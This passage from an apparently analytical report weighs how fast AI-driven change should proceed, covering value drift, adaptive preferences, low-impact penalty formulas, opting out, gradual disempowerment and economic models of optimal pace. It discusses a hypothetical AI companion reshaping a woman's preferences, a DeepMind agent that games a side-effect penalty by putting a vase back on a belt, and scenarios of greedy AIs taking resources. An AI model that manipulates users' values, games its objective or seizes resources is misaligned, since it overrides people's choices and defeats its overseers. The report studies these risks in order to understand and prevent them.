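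Hanson repeated the argument in 2023, when he predicted that technological and economic change would speed up more than 50-fold within about a century. If values kept pace, someone who lived for another forty years would see as much cultural change as 2,000 years would bring at today's rate. He calls the people of that future "unaligned" in the same sense as a badly designed AI. Readers objected that an AI might kill everyone, whereas human descendants have rarely wanted to kill their elders.

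If Hanson is right, a thoughtful person has a reason to want slow change, because she could then grow old among people whose values she recognized. But if values follow technology, slow change eventually leads to the same strange values as fast change. Going slowly would benefit people now alive, who would not have to live with those values, but it should not reassure anyone who cares about the values humanity ends up with.

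Hanson does not conclude that the world should slow down. He thinks that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had really understood what was coming, and that progress happened partly because they didn't. He cites nuclear power and human genetic engineering as changes that the public did foresee and reject. He worries that voters who can now see what AI may bring will stop it, then stop the next big change, until progress ends. But in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* he allows that we may just have been lucky so far, and that it may be worth considering a proposal to stop changing or to permit only widely approved changes.

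His claim about voting could support either side. If people like the future less when they understand it better, then knowing more would strengthen their resistance. But knowing the facts is only one part of reflection. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would be horrified, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He thinks something about a much better future is bound to horrify us too, so he hesitates to let people in the past veto the future. To accept that future, the people of 1800 would have needed to rethink some of their moral beliefs, as well as learn what was going to happen.

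The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on Hanson, explains why being glad that our ancestors did not stop change is a bad reason not to try to stop it ourselves. Almost anyone is glad that the process which produced her did not produce someone with different values instead. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad too. He proposes that we ask whether the ancient Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had not made our values more Greek. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he came to agree, then he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition.

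Hanson doubts that reason did much to change values. Carlsmith replies that if the Greeks would still be horrified after full reflection, their example gives us no reason to accept a future that would similarly horrify us. He also suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified they would be. Which of them is right matters for the question of pace because, if values mostly improve through argument and experience, people need time to work out which changes they accept, and a rapid takeoff could deprive them of it. If values mostly drift with economic competition, extra time would help only if people used it to resist the drift.

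Resisting value change could be dangerous. Hanson's 2012 reply compares political totalitarians, who control institutions to prevent unwanted political change, with "value totalitarians", who would control everything that shapes values. He thinks Muehlhauser and Salamon's plan would work only if AI whose goals can be clearly specified came early and was efficient, and if either every team chose good values or the first successful team stopped the others. He doubts the plan is feasible and fears the power it would require, though he admits it belongs among the options.

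The person who posted Hanson's reply answered that designers cannot avoid influencing an AI's values. If one method would produce a friendly AI and another an unfriendly one, choosing either determines what the AI will be like, and neither choice is brainwashing. A reader added that human generations differ very little from each other compared with how much people differ from a machine whose goal was to turn the Earth into computer hardware. Yudkowsky, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, rejected a similar charge against his own plans by saying that programmers should have an AI look for what the whole human species would support on reflection, rather than give it their personal values. These arguments are reasonable defences of choosing an AI's goals carefully, but they do much less to defend controlling how fast human culture changes, which would mean restraining people who already have values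 of their own.

### If AI changed people to fit the new world

Suppose a takeoff lasts three years and Maria hates the first year. Each evening she talks to an AI companion designed to help people adjust, and it gently steers her away from the things she misses. By the end of the third year, she says that the new world is wonderful and that she was silly to want a slower takeoff. If her later approval settles the matter, the fast takeoff served her interests.

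Philosophers have long distrusted approval of this kind. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing, to fit what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows. The widows were among the most deprived people in that society, but they had apparently learned not to expect anything better.

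Elster distinguished such preferences from learning by asking what would happen if the lost option came back. A resigned person would want it again, while someone who had tried both city and country life and come to prefer the city would not want to return to the country. If Maria had merely given up, this test could reveal it. The test would fail if the companion had changed her so thoroughly that she would refuse her old life if offered it.

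Two other questions may work better. One is whether the companion would have won her over to a bad world just as easily. If so, her approval is no evidence that this one is good. The other is whether Maria would have agreed to the treatment at the start if she had known exactly how it worked. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he changed, his earlier wish would horrify him, and Yudkowsky thinks the later view is the better guide to what Fred wants, because Fred himself had hoped to change. Likewise, if Maria had asked for help with her grief, her later contentment would count for much more than if a company had decided to remove her objections.

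An AI could also damage people's values without anyone intending it. In a 2018 post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the computer scientist Wei Dai compares human values to machine-learning systems, which often fail in situations unlike those they learned from. His first problem is that even an AI trying to help might give people power too quickly for their moral development to keep up, or offer them temptations they could not resist. His second is deliberate manipulation by AI. Hanson responds to the worry about persuasive AI in Quillette, arguing that people already face professional persuaders more skilled than themselves, and protect themselves by listening to several who compete. This would help Maria if some of the AIs she listened to had a reason to tell her what she was losing, but not if every company that sold one profited from her acceptance of the new world.

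Dai's first problem gives people a reason to want gradual change, because they may need familiar surroundings and time to think clearly about what matters. If so, a very fast takeoff could leave them less able to do that thinking. An AI could try to avoid this by working out what they would want on reflection before the takeoff began, but they would have to trust its answer without being well placed to check it.

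Slow change also alters what people want. If the change took forty years, Maria's granddaughter would grow up with machines that did all the work, and she would probably approve of them because she had known nothing else. Her approval would not be much more independent than Maria's. But during those years, many people would remember both ways of living and could tell her about the old one while there was still time to bring some of it back.

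## Whether an aligned AI would have to go slowly

According to the Alignment premise, an AI aligned with human interests would respect the limit on how fast people can adapt, and their wish for gradual change. Even if people have this limit and this wish, AI might improve explosively, or change some part of the world within a year, without going against anyone's interests. Three imagined cases help show when speed conflicts with people's interests.

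### Three cases

In the first case, the head of an AI company orders its most capable system to make the economy grow as fast as possible. The AI does so honestly, output doubles within a year, and millions of people lose occupations they had expected to keep until they retired. By Christiano's definition this AI is aligned, because it is trying to do what its operator wants. His stereotypical example of misalignment, from his AXRP interview, is an AI that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The AI in this case has no such goal of its own.

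Gabriel's list of possible targets for alignment includes instructions, intentions and interests. The AI has certainly followed its instructions. Whether it has followed the executive's intentions depends on what he took for granted. If he would have said, had anyone asked, that the result wasn't worth people losing their work, an AI that understood him properly would have slowed down or checked with him first. But he may have meant exactly what he said, and Gabriel notes that even a clearly expressed intention can be faulty. In that case, the AI has done what the executive intended and harmed the interests of the people who lost their work.

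A better understanding of the executive would not help those people. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), alignment research has tended to focus on a single operator, but people need to agree on principles for AI collectively so that some don't impose their views on the rest. The pace of change is an example, because one person's order would set it for a whole country.

Having the AI serve millions of customers instead would not necessarily help either. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that the preferences people reveal through their choices can be misinformed or harmful, and that a system that satisfies its users can still harm society. Each of Maria's clients might choose a cheaper AI bookkeeper and also wish that the town's trades would not disappear so quickly, but their purchases would reveal only the first preference.

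In the second case, a health agency asks an AI to end malaria. Suppose that trials and factories can keep up, so that within a year nobody catches the disease, and little else changes. The AI is aligned with the agency, and it is hard to think of a sensible account of human interests under which it has done wrong. People have to adjust somewhat, because more children survive and villages need more schools, but nobody would want malaria back to postpone that. If people's wish for gradual change took priority over all their other wishes, this AI would be misaligned, so that reading of the premise is wrong.

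In the third case, an AI in a group of data centres improves itself for a month, until it far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. It changes nothing outside them unless someone asks it to. This is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, but as long as nobody asks for anything, the AI has not overridden anyone's wish for gradual change.

The answer then depends largely on whose requests count. If a bank and a thousand other firms can each ask the AI to do their clerks' work, the result may be much like the first case. If everyone affected by a request could veto it, hardly anything would happen, because even a small change such as a new bus route usually has opponents. An AI that served people in general would need a rule between these two. For instance, it might carry out requests that mainly affect the person asking and leave changes that affect a whole town to a vote.

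Even an AI that waited for requests could change life outside the data centres, because people would act on what they expected it to do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Jedlička thinks that expecting superhuman AI could cause a similar break in social life, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a less dramatic version, in which firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. If students gave up accounting because the AI could do it, the country would run short of accountants, and people would soon ask the AI to help.

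### Undisturbed slow development

A reader of *Against Explosive Growth* on LessWrong gave the strongest reply to the Alignment premise, arguing that aligned growth can in principle coexist with "undisturbed slow development". The reader argued that greater intelligence makes an AI better at noticing small distinctions, so people are wrong when they imagine a superintelligence as an elephant too large to notice the ants under its feet.

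Human governments have to use crude rules because they know little about each citizen. A legislator who wanted to protect people from rapid change might set a single maximum pace for a whole country, which would be too slow for some people and too fast for others. A superintelligent AI could learn which changes each person wants at once and which they would rather have slowly, and try to match those preferences. People who wanted to live in a world that changed every week could do so somewhere else.

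Robots building factories in deserts or in space could then double output every year while life in a fishing village went on as before. This weakens the post's inference that explosive growth would mean AI was misdirected, because an AI that served humanity's considered wishes might allow such growth wherever it disturbed nobody.

Growth could even make slow lives easier to protect. If world output rose a thousandfold, the fast part of the world could use 0.1 percent of it to supply everyone now alive with what they consume today. But there would be no more coastline or farmland, and a village that wanted to stay the same would still occupy land that somebody else might want.

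### Could people opt out?

Suppose Maria's town votes to change slowly while the rest of the country changes quickly, and the AI respects the vote by changing nothing inside the town. Prices there could still rise. If Maria earns $40,000 a year and pays $12,000 in rent, she has $28,000 left. If incomes elsewhere triple and outsiders bid up the town's rents to match, she will owe $36,000 and have $4,000 left. Kulveit and colleagues fear a more extreme version, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable even as total output grows.

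Work would also be hard to protect. Maria's clients might stay loyal, but a local furniture maker who sells to other towns would have to compete with automated factories for customers who never voted to pay extra. A subsidy could keep him in business, and would cost very little in a rich enough world, but the town would then depend on the goodwill of whoever paid for it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need the citizens' taxes and labour. They point out that states that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can give them less attention.

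The town could hardly go slowly on security. If criminals elsewhere used AI to break into bank accounts, the town's bank would need equally advanced defences. The same would be true of disease and war. An AI could perhaps provide this protection in a way that people rarely noticed, but they would still be relying on a system that almost none of them understood.

Schooling is harder because the children did not vote. If the town's schools prepare them for life in the town, those who leave at eighteen will not have been educated for the world outside. But many will probably leave if the schools do prepare them for that world, and the town's way of life may not outlast their parents.

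Shared culture changes even for people who ignore most of it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as more conversation and entertainment passes through AI systems, people who avoid AI will lose touch with others. Some parts of culture might eventually require AI help, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system, leaving no practical way to opt out. A culture can also flourish while losing influence. Their example is the Indigenous peoples of North America, who remain marginal in the surrounding countries even though their artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people.

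The Amish show that opting out can work, at least when the surrounding society changes at an ordinary speed. Most do without cars or electricity from the grid, yet their North American population is roughly 400,000 and doubles about every twenty years. But they have depended on outsiders. High land prices have pushed many Amish families in Pennsylvania out of farming and into small businesses, which often sell to outsiders. They also needed the US Supreme Court, which in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had not considered what the children wanted.

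People can therefore develop slowly and undisturbed, but only if someone reserves land for them, defends them and gives their children a real choice. An AI aligned with human interests could set out to do this, but one aligned only with its developer would not do it unless the developer wanted it to.

### Putting pace into an AI's objective

Engineers would have to turn respect for people's pace into something an AI could calculate. Research on low-impact AI offers a starting point, although it began with a concern about accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their colleagues imagine a robot that knocks over a vase because this is the fastest way to move a box across a room. Its designer forgot to mention the vase, and no designer can mention everything. One solution is to reward the robot for its task but penalize it for changing anything else:

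score = R − w × D

R is the reward for the task, D is the distance between the actual world and some baseline, and w is the weight given to avoiding change. The robot considers only the box if w is zero, and does nothing if w is very large.

This formula penalizes the total amount of change rather than its speed. Suppose an AI can make ten units of change to a town, and each unit brings one point of benefit a year, starting in the year it arrives. The table shows the total benefit over ten years for three schedules, and what remains after two kinds of penalty, each with a weight of 1.

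| Schedule | Benefit | After penalty on total change | After penalty on each year's change, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units in the first year | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Two units a year for five years | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| One unit a year for ten years | 55 | 45 | 45 |

A penalty on total change subtracts ten points from every schedule the AI could choose, so the fastest schedule still scores highest. A heavier weight can stop the AI from making the change, but it cannot make the AI go slower. With a weight of 12, every schedule loses 120 points, and the AI does best by changing nothing.

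Adding up each year's change would make no difference either, because ten changes of one unit add up to the same total as one change of ten. If each year's change is squared before adding, the penalty is 100 points for ten units in one year but only ten points for one unit a year over ten years. Squaring fits the Adaptation premise if doubling the change in a year more than doubles the harm. With the squared penalty, the AI would choose the five-year schedule, which brings most of the benefits early without making all the changes at once.

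A cap on the pace of change would be simpler. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions possible restrictions on AI that improves itself, including limits on how much AI capability increases per month and enforced pauses at certain levels. But these would limit AI capability, while a cap meant to protect people's capacity to adapt would have to limit changes in daily life, which are much harder to measure.

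The hardest decision is what counts as change. Curing malaria would change the world a lot, so a simple measure of distance might penalize a cure as heavily as an epidemic that changed the world as much. Designers could give different changes different weights. For Maria, a cure for her brother might have a weight of zero, a higher income a small weight, and the loss of her town's customs a large one. The designers would then need to know what each person values and settle conflicts between those values.

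The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose that without any AI, people would change their town by two units a year, or ten units over five years. If the baseline is the town as it was at the beginning, the AI can raise its score by stopping people from making their own changes, for instance by blocking a new road. Amodei and his colleagues warned about this problem and suggested comparing the actual world with what would have happened if the AI had stayed passive. People's own ten units of change would then be part of the baseline and would not lower the AI's score.

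But if the AI had stayed passive, the people it cured of malaria would have died. Their survival adds to the distance from the baseline, so the AI could raise its score by collecting its reward for the cure and then letting them die of something else. Researchers call this offsetting. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated it in a simple simulation. They rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. When the baseline was a world where the agent had never acted, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

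The agent has no such incentive if each action is compared with doing nothing at that moment. This baseline is also the closest of these to a measure of pace, because it is updated as the world changes, so each year's change is measured from the year before. But it doesn't account for how much the world has already changed. An AI could change Maria's town by one unit a year for a century and never be penalized more than one point a year, even if nothing of the original town was left at the end.

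None of this solves the problem of many AIs acting at once. Suppose a thousand firms each have an AI that changes the town by 0.01 units in a year. With the squared penalty, each AI loses only 0.0001 points, and together they lose 0.1. A single AI that made the same total change of ten units would have lost 100 points. The combined penalty is so small because each AI compares the town with one in which the other 999 had carried on as usual, and so counts only its own small change. A limit on pace would have to cover their combined effect, and someone would need the authority to enforce it.

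### Would going slowly be enough?

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a LessWrong post, assumes most of what an optimist about gradual change could hope for. In its scenario, developers learn a lot from experiments on AI near the human level. They keep more capable AI under some control and use it to build defences against systems that try to run away. Superintelligent AI is fairly kind, and Earth becomes a protected zone. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority governs the solar system.

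The post's author still guesses that most biological humans will die, or die out, between ten and eighty years later. Or people might become digital minds without clearly having agreed to it, or have to leave their humanity behind much faster than they would like. The author considers both the kind assumptions and the eighty-year figure very unrealistic, and adopts them only to show that the outcome could be bad even so.

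The reasoning is evolutionary. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and if even one lineage of them tries to take as many resources as possible, its descendants will make up a growing share of the total. Suppose greedy AIs start with 1 percent of all resources and double their holdings every year, while restrained AIs hold the rest and increase their holdings by 50 percent a year. The greedy AIs would own half of everything after 16 years and more than 90 percent after 25. The author adds that such minds might go through hundreds or thousands of years of thought and change in one calendar year, so a takeoff that began smoothly could later become far too fast for people.

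The author learned to sympathize with empires by playing Factorio, a computer game about building factories on an alien planet. They tried not to harm the native creatures, but the only visible oil was in the middle of one of the creatures' colonies. Finding oil elsewhere took a long time, and the author kept thinking how much easier it would be without the colony. This is a good answer to the argument about elephants and ants, because an elephant that can see every ant may still want the ground they live on.

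The evolutionary argument has weak points. Restrained AIs might grow just as fast as greedy ones if they gathered resources first and used them for kind purposes later, so their share would not shrink. One reader noted that if AIs could make a region of space impossible to conquer, people there could survive even if they lost the rest of the universe. The author thinks intelligent AIs would probably see the danger and agree to prevent it, but worries that they might do so too late. The post does not support a figure as specific as ten to eighty years. But it makes a good case that protection for people has to last and that a slow start does not guarantee this.

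Another reader questioned whether pace matters much. On this view, people would stop making the decisions about their own future whether a takeoff lasted five months, five years or twenty. They would be like a dog whose family loves it but does not ask it whether to move house. The same reader still supported a halt to AI development, because each year of delay would give people another year of life.

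Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even without a lineage of greedy AIs. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well now because these systems depend on people. Wages make up about 60 percent of US output and consumer spending about 70 percent, so most production is by people and for people. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers who are willing to obey. Customs that badly harm the communities that practise them tend to die out with those communities. If AI could do all the work that people do in these systems, the systems could gradually move away from what people want.

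No AI would have to seize power for this to happen. Firms and officials would hand over decisions to AI because it made better ones. The handover could continue even if every AI did exactly what its operators asked. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, a co-author of the paper argued that even a personal AI perfectly aligned with its owner would not prevent competition from becoming a race to the bottom. People might not notice much at first. In one of the paper's models, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

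Attempts to correct the drift in one place could make it worse elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies to support everyone who had lost their wages, those people would no longer be poor, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Under relative disempowerment, Maria might be richer than she is today and still have no say in what happens to her town.

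Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual" to mean that no sudden leap in AI ability is needed, so the process could take ten years or a hundred. But part of their argument depends on speed. They expect AI to produce and test new ideas and entertainment much faster than people can, which would leave societies less time to develop resistance to the harmful ones. Slowing down would help with that, but it would not restore the bargaining power people lose when others no longer need their work.

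Jedlička objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that would hold them back, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people can decide not to adopt a technology. His objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and cultural resistance and explain how companies could use their growing wealth to weaken both. But they do not show that the companies would succeed. Since most Americans already say that AI is moving too fast, a future in which hardly anyone resists is difficult to believe.

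In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk, doubts that all humans would lose power. If AI did all the work and owned nothing, all income would go to the people who owned the AI, and they could use AI to invest that income well. He expects wealth and power to become much more concentrated, but he cannot see why the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies would lose control if truthful AI could warn them in advance. He guesses that all humans losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

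Formal control may not be enough to keep even those leaders in charge. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king does not decide how the government spends it. But English kings lost their power through open conflict as well as gradual change. Parliament had to fight a civil war against Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

If Davidson is right, though, the outcome could still be misaligned with human interests, because a world run for a few dozen people does not serve people in general, however well their AI systems obey them. Owning shares is also less secure than being able to earn a living. Maria can start again after losing her savings if she can still work as a bookkeeper, but if shares are her only source of income, a theft or a change in the law could ruin her.

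Davidson argues, more encouragingly, that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and correct it with help from AI. They would also have strong reasons to do so. But votes, strikes and protests might lose their force over the same years, so people would need to act early, when the harm was still small and easy to dismiss.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad for people. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might make better decisions for them. This is a serious challenge if human interests consist only of things like health, safety and comfort. But if people also have an interest in governing themselves, they could lose something important, quickly or slowly, even under an excellent AI.

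The Alignment premise is therefore false if it is about how fast AI itself may improve. An intelligence explosion need not be misaligned, since it could happen in data centres and change life outside only where people had agreed to it. The premise is much stronger if it is about imposing the effects on people. Suppose Maria's town loses its trades in two years because a developer wanted growth, when the AI could have let the town choose its own pace with little harm to anyone else. The AI has then failed to serve Maria, even if it did exactly what its developer wanted. If letting the town go slowly would have delayed a vaccine for millions of people, imposing the change might not be misaligned.

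## Weighing the gains of speed against the costs of adjustment

If letting Maria's town change slowly would delay a vaccine for millions of people, an AI that served people in general would have to weigh the harm of that delay against the harm of rushing the town. People may want gradual change, but they also want to stay alive and see their children healthy, and many would gladly take a tripled income within two years. The best pace for them overall depends on how much they would lose by waiting or hurrying.

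### A toy model of the best pace

The following toy model is this report's own. Suppose people make a welcome change of size D in equal yearly steps over T years, and each unit of change brings a benefit of b a year once it arrives. The average unit arrives T/2 years later than if everything changed at once, so the delay forgoes bDT/2 in benefits. People must absorb D/T units of change each year. If a year's adjustment cost is k times the square of that year's change, the total over T years is kD²/T.

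total cost = bDT/2 + kD²/T

Delay costs rise with T and adjustment costs fall with it. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

best T = √(2kD/b)

With b = 1, k = 50 and a change of size 1, the best time is ten years.

| Years taken | Delay cost | Adjustment cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 1 | 26 |

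A society that took half or twice the best time to make the change would have total losses only a quarter larger, so it would not need to know the best time exactly. If the best time were ten years, taking two years or fifty would be a much worse mistake.

Bigger changes should take longer. A change of size 1 should take ten years and a change of size 4 should take 20, so people would go through twice as much change each year during the larger one. The model therefore has no fixed speed limit. If the gains from AI are large enough, the best pace could be faster than anything people have lived through. More urgent changes should take less time. If each unit of the size 1 change brought four times the benefit, the best time would fall from ten years to five.

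The case for going slowly depends entirely on squaring the yearly change, as it did with the penalty on an AI's score. If adjustment costs rose only in proportion to the change, people should make every welcome change at once. Workers who lose their jobs when unemployment is high suffer larger losses, which suggests that adjustment costs rise more than proportionally, but not specifically that they rise with the square of the change.

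The result also depends on the assumptions that people want the change and that k is constant. Good AI tutors and counsellors might lower k by making adjustment easier, and halving it would cut the best time from ten years to about seven. The assumption of equal yearly steps matters much less. The best possible schedule starts faster and slows to a stop after about 14 years, but it lowers the total cost only from 10 to 9.4.

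The model also gives everyone the same b and k, and assumes that people who wait for a benefit eventually get it. Both assumptions fail when a change takes one person's job and saves another person's life, because the change affects the two people differently and the second could die if it came later.

### Slow movement between jobs

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) ask a narrower question about real economies: should a government slow the spread of a technology that replaces workers? They model the economy as a group of islands, each representing an occupation or part of an industry. The cost of using a new technology to do the work of some islands falls over time, and wages on those islands fall with it. Everyone earns more in the long run, but only a small share of the workers on a disrupted island can leave each year, because finding a new job or learning a new skill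 takes time.

Using data on American workers, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 2.7 percent of workers leave routine jobs each year, and 1.8 percent leave industries that compete with Chinese imports. At 2.7 percent a year, about three quarters of the workers would still be in routine jobs after ten years, and half after 26.

The planner in the model is a government that wants the greatest total welfare. In the basic version, it cannot pay displaced workers directly. It can only tax the use of the new technology and share the revenue equally among all households. Writing q for the amount of technology in use, the best tax rate τ in any year is

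τ = Σ (ℓw/m) × (χ/χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln w/∂ln q)

The sum runs over all the islands. For each one, ℓw is the total wages its workers earn, and m is spending on the new technology. The ratio χ/χ̄ compares the good that an extra dollar would do there with the good it would do for the average person. The last term is the percentage by which wages on the island fall when use of the technology rises by 1 percent.

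Suppose, for illustration, that total wages on a disrupted island are twice the spending on machines, an extra dollar does 20 percent more good there than on average, and 1 percent more machines lowers wages there by 0.2 percent. This adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, to the tax. As workers leave, the total wages that machines could lower shrink, and the tax falls towards zero.

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that automation cut the incomes of American workers in routine jobs by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000, and that these incomes recovered by 2025. The best policy would have taxed automation at 7.5 to 10 percent in the first decade and then phased out the tax. This would have prevented a welfare loss of 1 to 3 percent for these workers. Chinese imports hurt far fewer people, about 1.6 percent of the workforce, but reduced their welfare by 9.5 to 12 percent. A temporary tax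 of 5 to 10 percent on the imports would have reduced that loss only to a little under 9 percent.

They also study Colombia, which cut its tariffs by 37.5 percent over two years starting in 1990. By their calculation, Colombia should have removed its tariffs more gradually, with a quarter of the original level still in place in 2000. The rapid cut would have been right only if workers could change industries at a rate of about 20 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 3 percent.

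None of this means technology itself should improve more slowly. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower progress in either of their American cases, even if the government collects no tax. A small tax costs the economy very little because it discourages only those uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile, and it raises money the government can share out, whereas slower progress makes every use of the machine more expensive and raises no money. With the best tax in place, faster progress is always welcome, because a government that dislikes the effects can tax the technology until it spreads as slowly as before.

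Applied to AI, this reasoning supports letting researchers improve AI quickly while slowing its use in occupations where many people would lose their jobs. It does not address whether fast research is safe.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, add a second difficulty for displaced workers. In their model, a worker whose job disappears earns little while she looks for work or retrains, then earns more in a new occupation, but banks will not lend her enough against those later earnings to live on in the meantime.

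Suppose she can spend $30,000 a year now and $40,000 later. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to how much a person already spends, a dollar now is worth $1.33 later to her. Someone who kept his job and spends $45,000 in both periods values the two dollars equally. Firms decide how much to automate by using the market interest rate, which reflects his situation and ignores hers. They therefore automate too soon. In simplified form, with u′ for the value of an extra dollar, A for the displaced worker and N for the other, automation is excessive when

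u′(A now) / u′(A later) > u′(N now) / u′(N later)

Beraja and Zorzi model a government that can tax automation and encourage or discourage job changes, but cannot pay displaced workers enough to remove their need to borrow. They prove that this government should tax automation even if it doesn't care about equality. In the simple version of their model, the government can make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

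In a more detailed model fitted to the American economy since 1980, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without intervention, and 22 years under the best policy. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and disappears after about 25 years. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, but other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. Society as a whole gains 0.20 percent.

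That gain is small and uncertain. An earlier working paper by Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4 percent, twenty times as much, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the model's design. The benefit to displaced workers is substantial, though. A government would have to give the average worker about $20,000 in wage supplements to match it.

### What the two models leave out

Both models measure only earnings. They leave out the status people lose when they lose an occupation, the customs of a town that depended on it, and the time people need to learn whom to trust. Counting these losses would probably strengthen the case for going slowly. The models also leave out any lives the technology saves, which would strengthen the case for speed.

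The case for a tax depends on displaced workers having other jobs to move into. If AI took over many occupations at once, as Amodei fears, a tax would give a bookkeeper more time to adjust but would not help her find a lasting job.

Beraja and Zorzi's argument also depends on her income recovering. If she expected to stay poor, she would have no higher future earnings to borrow against, so the problem they identify would disappear even though she would be worse off. A government could still want to help her because she was poor, but only if it cared about equality. They add that AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. This makes their argument weaker for lawyers than for supermarket cashiers.

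The best policies in both models are moderate taxes that last a decade or more, and neither model supports a ban. The models give good reason to think that markets can automate too fast without intervention. But neither has been fitted to anything like a takeoff that replaces a large share of office work in three years, and they cannot be used to determine how many years such a transition should take.

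### What delay costs in lives

Many people can wait a few years for a higher income without much harm, but someone who dies before a cure arrives can't benefit from it. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so a fully effective remedy that arrived a year earlier could save roughly that many lives. It could also spare many more people weeks of fever and prevent lasting brain damage in children.

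Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that delaying AI would mainly harm people alive today. He sees AI as a way to speed up technology and growth, and he expects faster cultural change as well. He says someone who thinks cultural change is usually bad could reasonably want to slow all this down, but he sees little reason to postpone a change that will come anyway. During a delay, people would die before AI could produce treatments for ageing and disease. He thinks speeding up is better for people alive today unless AI is fairly likely to kill them, and he gives 15 percent as an example of a risk low enough to accept.

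Barnett is right that people who want delay should count these deaths. But even an inevitable change can do less harm if it comes slowly, and the workers it would harm are also among the people alive today.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate how much people would lose if superintelligent AI were delayed. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligent AI to a risky operation for a heart condition that would otherwise be fatal.

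His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at about the level of a healthy 20-year-old, or 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching the AI would kill everyone with probability x, launching it now instead of never raises life expectancy when

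(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If successful AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent.

People could also wait while researchers made the AI safer. The table gives some optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
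|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the middle row, a person who waits a year has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying first. If the starting risk is 20 percent, an immediate launch has an 80 percent chance of success, so the chance of dying first lowers her chance of a very long life by about 2 percentage points. A year of safety research also lowers the risk by about 2 points, so there is little reason to wait for long. At a starting risk of 50 percent, a year of research lowers the risk by about 5 points, and waiting is clearly worthwhile.

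Bostrom's more detailed versions often favour reaching superintelligent AI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers could learn much more by studying the actual system.

These models weigh deaths against safety and leave out the harm of having to adjust, but they show how large that harm would have to be to justify waiting. If the launch were perfectly safe, then with Bostrom's lifespans, the average person would lose about 34 years of expected life from a one-year delay. Hardly any loss of income or customs could outweigh that, and someone with 1,400 years ahead of her would have plenty of time to recover from three very bad years. If successful AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, she would lose about six months from the same delay. Many people might give up six months to avoid losing their occupation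 and watching their town fall apart.

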